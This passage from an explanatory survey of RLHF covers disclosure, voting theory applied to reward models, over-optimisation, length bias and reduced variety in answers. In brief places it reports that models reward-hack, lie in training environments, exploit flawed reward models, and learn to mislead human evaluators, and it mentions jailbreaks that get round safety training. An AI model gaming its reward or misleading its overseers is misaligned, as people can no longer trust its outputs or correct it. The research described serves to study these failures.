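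*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also describes difficulties with AI judges and layered safeguards. AI judges disagreed with people in up to 10%, 22% and 46% of cases in three sets of experiments, and someone has to make sure that the judge is trustworthy. Layered safeguards help only if they fail for different reasons, and such safeguards may be hard to find because many of RLHF's problems also affect other kinds of machine learning.

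Their other main proposal was disclosure. They listed eleven kinds of information that could reveal risks:

| Part of the process | What a company should disclose |
|---|---|
| Human feedback | Its pretraining data; how it chose and trained labellers; how it chose the examples they judged; the type of feedback; its quality checks and how consistently labellers judged |
| Reward model | The loss function and how it treats disagreement; the results of tests, including attempts to break the model |
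| Policy | The results of tests, including attempts to break it and checks for risky abilities such as deception |
| Systemic measures | Internal and external audits; expected risks and failures; plans for monitoring and correcting failures |

In 2022, the InstructGPT paper would have met most of the critics' requests for details about human feedback. The critics were asking companies to disclose the same kind of details about the systems they were now selling. If publishing the details might help others misuse the technology, a company could show them to auditors in private.

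### What developers disclose in 2026

Developers now publish long documents called system cards with their main models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, runs to more than 200 pages. Most of it concerns the policy and systemic measures. It covers dangerous abilities, attacks by users, honesty, monitoring inside the company and tests by outsiders. One section covers reward hacking and lying in reinforcement-learning environments, a problem the 2023 survey had described in general terms.

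The card's introduction has much less about people. One sentence describes the aim of post-training, the training after the initial learning from text, as an assistant that follows the values in Anthropic's constitution. According to two sentences on crowd workers, Anthropic hires them through data-work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing" and requires fair pay and safe workplace practices. These passages do not cover how many workers there were, how Anthropic selected them or how often they agreed. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the November card for the next models, that the training section had not meaningfully changed.

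OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has a similar balance, with about one page on data and training and about fifty on alignment and whether people can monitor the model. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research contributed outside tests. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), written for the European Union's AI Act, covers types and quantities of training data. In its safety overview, OpenAI attributed the model's better alignment to changes ranging from the pretraining data to "our grading during reinforcement learning". The critics had wanted to know in detail how a company grades answers.

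The brevity may be partly because labellers' comparisons now provide a smaller share of the feedback, while automatic checks and AI judges provide more. But readers can't tell how large that share is without details of the process.

Independent scores show a similar lack of openness about how companies build their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) assessed how much developers disclose. The average score was 41 out of 100, down 17 points in a year (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). Part of the fall comes from stricter and partly new criteria, so it may overstate how much more secretive companies became. OpenAI and five other companies scored zero for information about the model itself, such as its size and components. The models assessed were at least a generation older than those of 2026. *The 2024 Foundation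 Model Transparency Index* (2024) also assessed whether developers disclose what they pay for data labour.

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* observes that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly focus on sharing information privately. Casper and colleagues had accepted private disclosure for sensitive details, and it can let an auditor check a company's claims. But academics studying how labellers' judgements shape a current chatbot can't use information that only an auditor has seen.

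## Whose preferences: disagreement and voting theory (from 2023)

InstructGPT's reward model gave every answer a single score, although its labellers disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons. The 32-author critique called this a fundamental problem. Some researchers measured how much people disagree and whose opinions the trained models' answers match. Others used voting theory to work out what a reward model does when people want different things.

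### Whose opinions the answers match

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls by the American pollster Pew Research. Pew had recorded each respondent's age, income, politics and religion, so the answers could be broken down for 60 groups as well as for the whole sample. Santurkar and colleagues put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and recorded the probability each model gave to each option.

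They scored the match between a model and a group, averaged over questions, as

match = 1 − W / (N − 1)

where N is the number of options and W is how far, on average, one set of answers has to move along the scale to become the other. Suppose everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale. A model that always picks the next option, "a fair amount", scores 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. One that always picks "not at all" scores 0.

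Every one of the 60 groups was closer to the overall population than any of the models. Most models matched the population about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback did worse than its earlier ones. These are the scores for davinci, which had learned only from text, and text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had also trained with reinforcement learning:

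| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The match got worse for every group, but least for liberals and high earners. Part of the drop has little to do with politics, because text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of its probability on one option for most questions, and no real group is that unanimous. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, which exaggerates even Democrats' support for him.

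The groups that OpenAI's tuned models matched best resemble the labellers in the InstructGPT paper, who were mostly young and well educated. People over 65, who were almost absent from that project, matched poorly. This suggests that labellers' views carried over into the models, but it doesn't prove it, because OpenAI had not said who labelled the data for the models it sold. AI21's tuned model also stayed close to its untuned ones. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group usually improved the match slightly, but by about the same amount for most groups, so the gaps between them remained.

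All nine models are long obsolete, so their scores don't measure the politics of a chatbot in 2026. The scores also come from American multiple-choice questions, and a model may express different views in conversation.

### PRISM: asking people in 75 countries

For a newer project, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through the research platform Prolific to judge models' answers. In late 2023 the participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Each was asked to have two conversations on any topic, two about something that mattered to their values and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect". Kirk and colleagues did not tell participants what makes an answer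 good, whereas OpenAI had chosen and instructed its labellers so that they would agree.

Before the conversations, participants rated how important various qualities were in a model. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89 out of 100, with fairly little spread. Reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54, with answers spread across the scale. Ratings also differed when several people had asked nearly the same question, such as whether God exists.

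The ranking of the 21 models depended on who was rating them. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model ranked seven places higher among participants born in Africa than it did overall, and a Llama model of the same size ranked seven places lower among those born in Asia. In the sample chosen to represent the United States, the most popular model won only 45% of the time against three others picked at random.

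Four equally good models would each win 25% of the time, so 45% is a clear lead. No single model was most people's favourite, but that doesn't show that their values conflict. People can also choose differently because of an answer's length or a refusal, or because they rate carelessly.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated what happens when a small panel picks a model for everyone. They drew 100 people at random, took the panel's highest-rated model and checked how the wider American sample had rated it. All-male panels chose worse for the sample as a whole than representative panels did. All-white panels chose slightly better for the whole sample but worse for the non-white people in it. A developer who looks only at the average can therefore miss that a choice leaves a minority worse off.

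### What a reward model does with disagreement

In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved what happens when one reward model learns from people who want different things. They call anything that affects a person's choice but isn't an input to the reward model "hidden context", such as the labeller's identity, their mood or the instructions they were following.

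Write p(a, c) for the share of people who prefer answer a to answer c. Suppose labellers compare every pair equally often, there is unlimited data, and the reward model can give each answer any score. Then the loss that InstructGPT used is lowest when, for every answer a,

Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ p(a, c)

where both sums run over all the other answers c. The left side is the number of wins the reward model predicts for a, counting one contest against each rival, and the right side is the number a actually gets. Ernst Zermelo had found the same equation in 1929 while working out how to rank the players in a tournament. An answer with a higher score always has more predicted wins, so the reward model ranks answers by their actual wins.

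InstructGPT's engineers unintentionally chose a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks options by counting their wins over all rivals. It is named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda.

### Does the majority win?

Critics often say that under RLHF the majority wins. Chakraborty and colleagues, for example, argued in 2024 that it may follow a majority group and ignore a minority. With only two possible answers this is right, but with three it can be wrong. Suppose 60% of people rank A over B over C, and 40% rank B over C over A. Labellers compare each pair equally often:

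| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 |

A beats both rivals by 60 to 40 and is the first choice of most people. But B has the highest Borda score, because everyone prefers it to C. Solving the equation above gives B a score about 0.31 higher than A's, so the reward model predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, although 60% prefer A. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the best policy multiplies the odds of B against A by about four million.

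B is a defensible choice because everyone ranks it first or second, whereas 40% of people rank A last. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes Borda as a rule that favours broadly acceptable answers and marks down polarising ones. The usual complaint is that Borda favours bland answers.

C's influence is more awkward. Nobody prefers C to B, but A would win if C were left out. Adding slightly reworded copies of C helps B further, since each copy gives B a full win and A only 0.6 of one. Language models routinely produce such near-copies, so the winner can depend on how many versions of an answer are in the data. Procaccia and colleagues proved that ordinary reward learning has this weakness and proposed giving less weight to answers that have close neighbours, which requires the developer to decide what counts as close.

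The result also depends on how a company prepares its labels. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems take a majority vote on each pair before training. The reward model then ranks answers by how many other answers they beat, a different voting rule, named after Arthur Copeland. In the example, A beats two answers, B beats one and C beats none, so A wins.

According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Xiao and colleagues showed in 2025 that RLHF does respect majorities when a company asks only one person about each pair, as InstructGPT mostly did. For the recorded labels, this follows directly, because the only label on a pair is also the majority label. But a lone labeller picks B over A 40% of the time, so the majority in the data may not be the majority among people.

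### What comparisons leave out

Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with two options, in which the majority does win and that is the problem. A chatbot helps American students apply to college and can mention Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay. Most users are well off and would rather read about something else. Suppose the information costs each of those 80% one point of satisfaction and gains each of the other 20% twenty points. Including it raises average satisfaction by

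0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2

But 80% of comparisons go against it, so the reward model learns to leave it out. They proved that no method could reliably do better with this kind of data, because the same percentages can come from a population where the grants are vital to a few people or from one where nobody minds much. Rankings by reward and by average satisfaction do agree if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, as labellers' mistakes may, but differences in students' incomes do not.

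Labellers who know how the votes are counted can also gain by lying. In the example with three answers, if the 60% who prefer A claim to like C better than B, then B beats C in only 40% of comparisons, B's Borda score drops from 1.4 to 0.8, and A wins. There is little reason to suspect paid contractors of organising this, but a public vote on a chatbot's behaviour would attract people who would.

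As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each answer a range of scores, which is wider where people's feedback conflicts. They tested them on Anthropic's data, in which some labellers had picked the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. An ordinary reward model trained on both sets scored the harmful answer higher in 25% of tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training. When they judged each answer by the low end of its range, one version of the new model cut this to 13%, and its accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. They did not train a chatbot on these reward models.

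### Choosing the voting rule on purpose

Vincent Conitzer, who had spoken at the 2023 workshop on preferences, and eleven co-authors argued in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that if a reward model is an electoral system, developers should choose it deliberately. They asked which people should give feedback, what form it should take, and how developers should combine and use it. The same questions arise for a written constitution, a list of principles that an AI judge applies in place of labellers, because someone has to decide whose principles go into it.

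Social choice theorists compare voting rules by their axioms, the conditions a fair rule ought to meet. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, tested reward learning against two of them:

- **Pareto optimality:** if everyone prefers one answer to another, the reward model must score it higher.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if a single ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model is able to represent that ranking, it must produce it.

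Borda fails the majority condition, as the example with three answers shows, but it always satisfies Pareto optimality. Ge and colleagues proved that a reward model can fail both. They assumed, as Zhu and colleagues had, that the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, so the model can't score each answer independently. A cut-down version of their proof needs four answers:

| Answer | First feature | Second feature |
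|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.01 | 0.005 |

Suppose 60% of people rank them A, B, D, C and 40% rank them D, C, B, A, so everyone prefers D to C. A weighted sum can produce either ranking, with weights of 1 and 4 for the majority's and −1 and 0 for the minority's. But fitting the Bradley–Terry model to everybody's comparisons gives weights of about 0.19 and 0.13, which score D roughly 0.001 lower than C.

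This happens because the large differences between answers determine the weights. Most people prefer A and B, which are far from C and D, so the first feature gets a positive weight. D has slightly less of that feature than C, and its unanimous win over C hardly affects the fit because the two answers are so similar. Ge and colleagues proved that, apart from trivial cases, replacing the Bradley–Terry loss with any other convex loss (one whose curve never bends downwards) does not avoid the problem.

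The theorem is striking, but the harm in this example is small. With β at 0.02, the best policy lowers D's odds against C by only about 6%. Training also adjusts a real reward model's features, although Halpern and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy extended the result to richer models. Ge and colleagues presented their work as a way to compare methods and did not claim to outperform RLHF.

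They also designed a rule that meets both conditions. Among the answers that some set of weights can put first, it chooses the one that beats the most rivals, then fills second place in the same way. It never ranks an answer above one that everybody prefers. The rule requires knowing which answer the majority prefers in every pair, and real datasets are rarely that complete. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a more practical algorithm that works with incomplete comparisons. It violated both conditions less often than the Bradley–Terry model on real and synthetic data. It still handles only weighted sums, and making it efficient for large numbers of answers remains an open problem.

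### How much satisfaction can be lost

Breaking an axiom may or may not matter to users. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured the damage directly. They gave each user a satisfaction between 0 and 1 for each answer, and assumed that a user prefers x to y with probability

σ(k [u(x) − u(y)])

where u is that user's satisfaction and k is how reliably users pick the answer they like better. The distortion of a training method is the best achievable average satisfaction divided by the average satisfaction that the method delivers, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that users could end up with half of what was possible. The bounds depend on the quantity

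D(k) = (k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

which is about 2.5 when k is 5.

| Method | Distortion if the policy can move freely | Distortion if it must stay near the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Any method with one comparison per user | at least D(k) | at least D(k) |
| Nash learning | D(k) | D(k) |
| RLHF and DPO | more than D(k), at most D(k)² | can grow exponentially with k |

Nash learning is the method of Munos and colleagues, which trains a policy to hold its own against any rival.

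To show that some loss is unavoidable, Gölz and colleagues constructed a population whose comparisons don't reveal the best answer. Suppose k is 5 and 2.5% of users get a satisfaction of 1 from one special answer and nothing from the rest. The other 97.5% get nothing from the special answer and 0.01 from each of the rest. The special answer averages about 0.025 and the others about 0.01, so it is about 2.5 times as good, but every comparison splits 50–50. The few strong preferences exactly cancel the many weak ones because the curve σ flattens out, giving a strong preference less than its proportional weight. With one comparison from each user, a method can only guess which answer is special.

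The upper bounds come from replacing the curve with straight lines just above and below it. If the curve were straight, an answer's share of wins would reveal its average satisfaction exactly. Using the lines instead can loosen the bound by a factor of D(k). A Nash policy's answers win at least half of their comparisons with the best policy's answers, so the proof compares the two policies directly and the factor applies once. The Borda winner can lose to the best answer head to head, and is only sure to do at least as well as the best answer against the average rival. The proof therefore has to compare both answers with that rival, and the factor applies twice.

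RLHF can do much worse when the policy has to stay near its starting model. Suppose most people love answer Z, but the starting model almost never writes it, so the policy can only learn to favour X, which most people like a little, or Y, which only a tiny minority likes. If labellers mostly compare answers with Z, the scores of X and Y depend almost entirely on how often each beats Z. Both nearly always lose, but the minority can give Y slightly more wins, so the policy learns to favour Y.

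This case requires labellers to compare answers the policy will never write. InstructGPT's labellers judged outputs from OpenAI's own models, which reduces the mismatch, and Gölz and colleagues left open how bad RLHF can be when there is no mismatch. All these figures are for worst cases and don't measure how much satisfaction users of any chatbot have lost. An average can also hide one group's losses, as PRISM showed, and *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) studies guarantees for groups.

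Asking each person for more than one comparison may be an easier solution. Halpern and colleagues describe two proofs that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of people and how common each type is. A developer could then pursue average satisfaction, protect the worst-off group or choose some other goal. InstructGPT's labellers ranked several answers at once, so OpenAI was already collecting multiple comparisons per person in 2022, but its loss function ignored who had made each one.

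### Replies to the voting theorists

Defenders of a single reward can point out that every voting rule has some flaw. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are at least three options and people may rank them in any order, no rule for combining the rankings meets all three of these modest conditions: if everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too; the group's order of any two options depends only on how people rank those two; and no single person always gets their way. Borda fails the second condition, which is why C could affect whether A or B ranked higher.

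This answers some of the criticism. It is no great scandal that RLHF breaks one of Arrow's conditions, since every alternative based on rankings does as well. But Arrow's theorem doesn't excuse ranking C above D when everyone prefers D, because every standard voting rule avoids that. Nor does it make the choice of rule unimportant. In the example with 60% and 40%, four rules give three different results:

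| Rule | How a developer would apply it | Answer given |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | Train a reward model on individual comparisons | B |
| Copeland | Take a majority vote on each pair first | A |
| Maximal lottery | Use Nash learning | A |
| Random dictatorship | Follow one person drawn at random | A 60% of the time, B 40% |

The table ignores the KL penalty. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses random dictatorship as its main example of a rule under which nobody can gain by lying. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) says preference training methods are "not value-neutral optimization procedures", and the table supports this.

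A more practical reply is that a product needs a default. Most requests are for help with things like code, recipes or travel, and people want much the same thing from the answers. PRISM's participants largely agreed about the value of accuracy and fluency. For contested questions, a company may reasonably prefer an answer that few people hate, and users can ask for a different style or point of view. This is a good argument for having a default, but it doesn't show that a company should set it using comparisons from a few dozen contractors.

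Developers can also train several reward models. Some methods sort people into groups and fit a model to each. In 2025, Halpern and three colleagues proposed a small set of reward models whose combined votes reproduce the population's disagreements without grouping people. A chatbot could then show several answers, look for a compromise, vary its answers or match them to the user. Personalised methods estimate each user's preferences from a handful of choices by treating each person as a mixture of a few common types.

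Personalisation avoids the need to aggregate preferences on questions that concern only the user, such as how long an answer should be. The main technical difficulty is that few users make enough comparisons to train a model of their own. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation can also narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe. Some decisions affect other people, so a company still needs some rules for everyone. For example, whether a chatbot should help write an insulting message about a neighbour can't depend only on the preferences of the person who asks.

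The assumption that one score function can serve everyone, with disagreement treated as noise, therefore describes people inaccurately. Some disagreement is noise, but PRISM and the opinion polls leave little doubt that much of it reflects real differences in preferences. The single score is better as an engineering shortcut, and it works well where people mostly agree. Where they don't, it produces a compromise that nobody chose, though often a defensible one.

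### What the laboratories changed

Academic work has affected how researchers describe RLHF more than how companies are known to train their models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists personalisation, Nash learning and maximal lotteries as ways to make the voting rule explicit, but calls some of the links to social choice "preprint-level rather than settled practice". Companies commonly take a majority vote on each pair, which does change the voting rule, but according to Halpern and colleagues they do this because they regard disagreement as noise.

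Some laboratories have asked the public how their models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic worked with the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project on an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. Anthropic turned the popular ones into a constitution and trained a model on it. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in various countries to judge answers on contested topics. It compared their views with its Model Spec, which sets out the behaviour it wants from its models, and revised parts of the document.

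These projects gave the public a say in the written rules but did not change how the reward model calculates scores. The rules may be the better place to start, because people can read a rule and argue about it, which they can't do with a score. But a vote on principles also needs a voting rule, and the company still decides which principles to adopt and how to apply them when they conflict.

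## Experiments outside the laboratories: does human approval track quality? (from 2023)

The voting theorists studied how to combine judgements from people who want different things, but each judgement can also be mistaken. A labeller may prefer an answer because it is long, confident or flattering, and training then produces more answers like it. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported such cases. From 2023 university groups could train models with human feedback themselves, and they measured how closely approval tracks quality. They tested two of the laboratories' assumptions: that people can judge answers well enough, and that a reward model is accurate enough to optimise if a KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point.

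### How universities got the tools

PPO is awkward to program because it usually keeps four networks in memory at once: the policy, a frozen copy of the starting model, the reward model, and a network that estimates how well a half-written answer will score. Open libraries handled most of this work. Hugging Face maintains TRL, which dates from 2020. The open-source group CarperAI wrote trlX, and researchers at the Allen Institute for AI released RL4LMs. Outsiders also needed a good model to train, and they got one when Meta released LLaMA to researchers in February 2023. Its 7-billion-parameter version was small enough for a university's machines.

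*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced human labellers with language models. The team, mostly at Stanford, created 13 simulated annotators by giving OpenAI's models different instructions and examples. During training, the team also reversed a quarter of the simulated choices at random, because real people are inconsistent. A thousand simulated comparisons cost $6, compared with about $300 for crowdworkers.

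To check the simulation, Dubois and colleagues paid 16 crowdworkers to judge 10,000 pairs of answers. They had picked these 16 from 34 candidates for agreeing with the researchers more than 70% of the time, much as OpenAI had screened its labellers. The simulated pool matched the majority of three crowdworkers on 65% of comparisons, and a further crowdworker matched it on 66%. They then trained LLaMA with several methods, once on simulated choices and once on human ones. The table gives the share of comparisons each model won against OpenAI's text-davinci-003:

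| Method | Trained and judged by simulation | Trained and judged by people |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best of 1,024 answers, picked by a reward model | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Imitating the best of many answers | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Imitating demonstrations only (the starting point) | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Imitating the preferred answer in each pair | 36.6% | 37.9% |

The percentages in the two columns differ, but the order is the same. The rank correlation between the columns was 0.98 across all the systems tested (1 means an identical order) and 0.94 for the models the team had trained itself. A student could therefore find out cheaply which method was likely to work before paying anyone.

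The simulation was a poor substitute for people for training the final model. Human judges gave the PPO model trained on simulated choices a win rate of 43%, no better than the model it started from. The method also needs a judge much stronger than the model being trained, so the developers of the strongest model can't use it.

The Allen Institute later published full post-training recipes for its open Tülu models, so that anyone could repeat the training. Tülu 3, released in November 2024, came with its data, code and tests, and combined imitation, DPO and training on automatic checks. The institute's Olmo 3 models, released in November 2025, also came with their pretraining data, which Meta does not publish for Llama.

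In March 2024 the institute also released RewardBench, a public test for reward models. Each item has a prompt, a good answer and a worse one that often contains a subtle error, and the reward model passes if it scores the good answer higher. The items cover chat, safety and reasoning. Reward models soon did very well on it. RewardBench 2, from 2025, has harder items, most with one good answer and three bad ones, and reward models scored about 20 points lower on it.

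Outsiders still could not repeat what the companies did. They lacked the companies' instructions to labellers, the comparisons behind ChatGPT, and any record of what hundreds of millions of users liked. Most of their experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters and a few tens of thousands of comparisons. The results show what the method can do under known conditions, but they don't establish whether a commercial chatbot behaves the same way.

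### The curve of over-optimisation

The central result about reward models came from OpenAI, where Gao and colleagues found in 2022 that true quality rises and then falls while the reward model's score keeps climbing.

The effect doesn't require reinforcement learning. A developer can leave the policy alone, sample n answers and keep the one with the highest score. For this method, called best-of-n, the distance from the starting model has an exact formula:

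KL divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n

With d for its square root, Gao and colleagues found that true quality follows

true score = d(a − bd)

which peaks at d = a/(2b). Here are some values for a = 1 and b = 0.2, constants chosen only for illustration:

| Answers sampled | KL divergence | d | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

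With these constants, the peak comes at about 1,400 answers. Sampling more than that makes the chosen answer worse, although its learned score keeps going up. Gao and colleagues settled on the formula using up to 1,000 samples, then tested whether it still held at 60,000.

Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall by itself. Suppose the learned score is true quality plus independent noise, both following a bell curve. The expected true quality of an answer is then

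learned score × V / (V + N)

where V is the variance of quality, N is the variance of the noise, and both scores are measured from their averages. If V and N are equal, an answer that scores 2 points above average is really only 1 point better. That is disappointing, but more optimisation still helps a little. For quality to fall, the reward model's errors must take a different form. It might, for example, overrate a kind of answer that was rare in its training data.

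Gao and colleagues had used a large reward model in place of people. In AlpacaFarm, Dubois and colleagues trained models on crowdworkers' choices and had people judge the results. Win rates rose and then fell, as Gao's curve predicts. The 13 noisy simulated annotators reproduced the fall. A single GPT-4 judge, much more consistent than people, did not. It also rated best-of-1,024 far above PPO, while human judges ranked them the other way round. Dubois and colleagues suspected that inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model, which is easier to exploit. A researcher who tests only against one consistent AI judge may therefore miss the fall in win rates.

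*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments to measure quality and found that the formula Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also described DPO and its relatives. The best-of-n formula fitted about as well, so the exact shape of the curve remains uncertain.

### How much of the improvement is length?

Answers get longer after RLHF, and OpenAI had already noticed that its trainers liked long ones. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured how much of the improvement from RLHF the added length explains. They trained LLaMA with TRL on three sets of comparisons. WebGPT contains people's comparisons of long answers to general questions. Stack contains preferences taken from votes on technical questions at the website Stack Exchange. RLCD contains pairs of replies that a language model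 deliberately made better or worse.

They sorted answers into groups of similar length, 20 tokens wide, and compared scores before and after PPO within each group. Any gain inside a group must come from something other than length. They also ran PPO with no learned reward model at all. The reward was simply

1 − |length / L − 1|

where L is a target length. With L at 156 tokens, an answer of 156 tokens earns 1 and an answer of 78 tokens earns 0.5, whatever it says.

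| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

A reward that ignored the content of answers did about as well as one learned from tens of thousands of comparisons. The judges were AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators, which tend to rate long answers higher, so the result partly reflects their bias.

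Longer answers did not always win, though. On WebGPT, Singhal and colleagues also sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest. These averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time, while answers from the model trained on the length reward averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. The KL penalty seems to account for the difference. A model can lengthen its answers by repeating itself, but repetition takes it far from the starting model, so the penalty pushes it towards fuller descriptions instead. Without the penalty, the win rate fell from 56% to 53% on WebGPT and from 64% to 51% on RLCD.

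The bias came mainly from the reward models. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched the recorded preference in only 56% to 63% of pairs, but the reward models relied heavily on length because it is easy to learn and most other features are hard. Singhal and colleagues tried removing pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. This worked very well on Stack, where the new model wrote 148 tokens on average, compared with 257 for ordinary PPO, and the judges preferred it 57% of the time. On WebGPT the reward model trained on balanced data was barely better than guessing, and on RLCD the result was worse than ordinary PPO.

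Evaluators can correct for length even when training doesn't. In 2024 Dubois and three colleagues added such a correction to AlpacaEval, a public ranking that grew out of AlpacaFarm. They fitted a statistical model to the judge's choices, including the difference in length as one term, and used it to calculate which chatbot would have won if the answers had been equally long. The correction raised the ranking's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots and vote, from 0.94 to 0.98. So models do differ in ways people value beyond length. But the correction only removes a bias that someone has already identified, and it doesn't make the trained model's answers any shorter.

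### Better on new tasks, less varied

Another experiment found a real benefit from RLHF, even though the findings on length make it look like a trick. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) tested whether models cope with inputs unlike those they trained on. (The lead author, Robert Kirk of University College London, is not the Kirk of the PRISM dataset.) They trained LLaMA to summarise Reddit posts and then gave it news articles. They also took AlpacaFarm's models, which had learned to follow simple instructions, and gave them instructions with several steps that build on one another. GPT-4 judged the results.

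RLHF beat imitation on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. On news articles, however, the performance of both kinds of model dropped by about the same amount, so RLHF was still better but no more adaptable. On the multi-step instructions, the hardest change, RLHF lost much less performance than imitation. This is good evidence for the method, because chatbot users constantly type things that no developer expected.

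Theorists have started to explain how RLHF generalizes. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) proved that the gap between performance on the training data and on new data shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the amount of training data. Like Zhu and colleagues, they assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of features and that the data cover those features well.

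The drawback was that RLHF made summaries less varied. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts and measured how much they differed in wording, in meaning, and in whether they contradicted one another. After RLHF, summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning, but the contradiction measure hardly changed. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike, as if the model were using one style for all of them. The team found no meaningful difference in variety on instruction-following, perhaps because its measures suit short texts.

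When Kirk and colleagues raised the KL penalty, both quality and the variety of answers to a single prompt fell. A stronger penalty should preserve variety, since it keeps the policy near a more varied model, and they left open why it didn't.

Casper and colleagues had pointed out that variety matters for some tasks and not for others. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) counted only differences among answers that were good enough to use. Preference-trained models scored higher by this measure because more of their answers qualified. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* found that imitation training, which comes before reward-based training, also affects variety, but of a different kind. The loss of variety has persisted as human feedback has become less dominant, and *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens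 of Overtraining* (2026) studies it in models trained on verifiable rewards.

### Is a KL penalty enough?

These experiments only partly support the assumption that a penalty makes a learned reward safe to optimise. The penalty clearly helps, and in the length experiments it made a silly reward moderately useful. But it discourages good changes as well as bad ones. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the penalty on WebGPT, the average answer shrank from 230 tokens to 120, and the judges preferred ordinary PPO. Gao and colleagues had found that the penalty worked much like stopping training early.

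Better reward models help more directly. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, larger reward models and more data both raised the peak, provided there were at least about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, the reward models were hardly better than guessing. A larger policy gained less from training but did not exploit the reward model more, which is reassuring for companies with very large models. A good score on RewardBench is less reassuring, because it shows that a reward model can rank answers somebody else has written, while problems arise when a policy finds answers by searching for high scores.

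The assumption therefore holds for moderate optimisation but fails for heavy optimisation, and the learned score does not show where it starts to fail. To find that point, a developer has to ask people whether the answers are still getting better, which works only if people can tell.

### When people can't spot the errors

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on tasks with known answers. The team came from Tsinghua, Berkeley, Anthropic, New York University and George Washington University. In the first task, a model read a question about a long story, chose one of two answers and argued for it. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a puzzle. The team trained 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder with PPO, using trlX.

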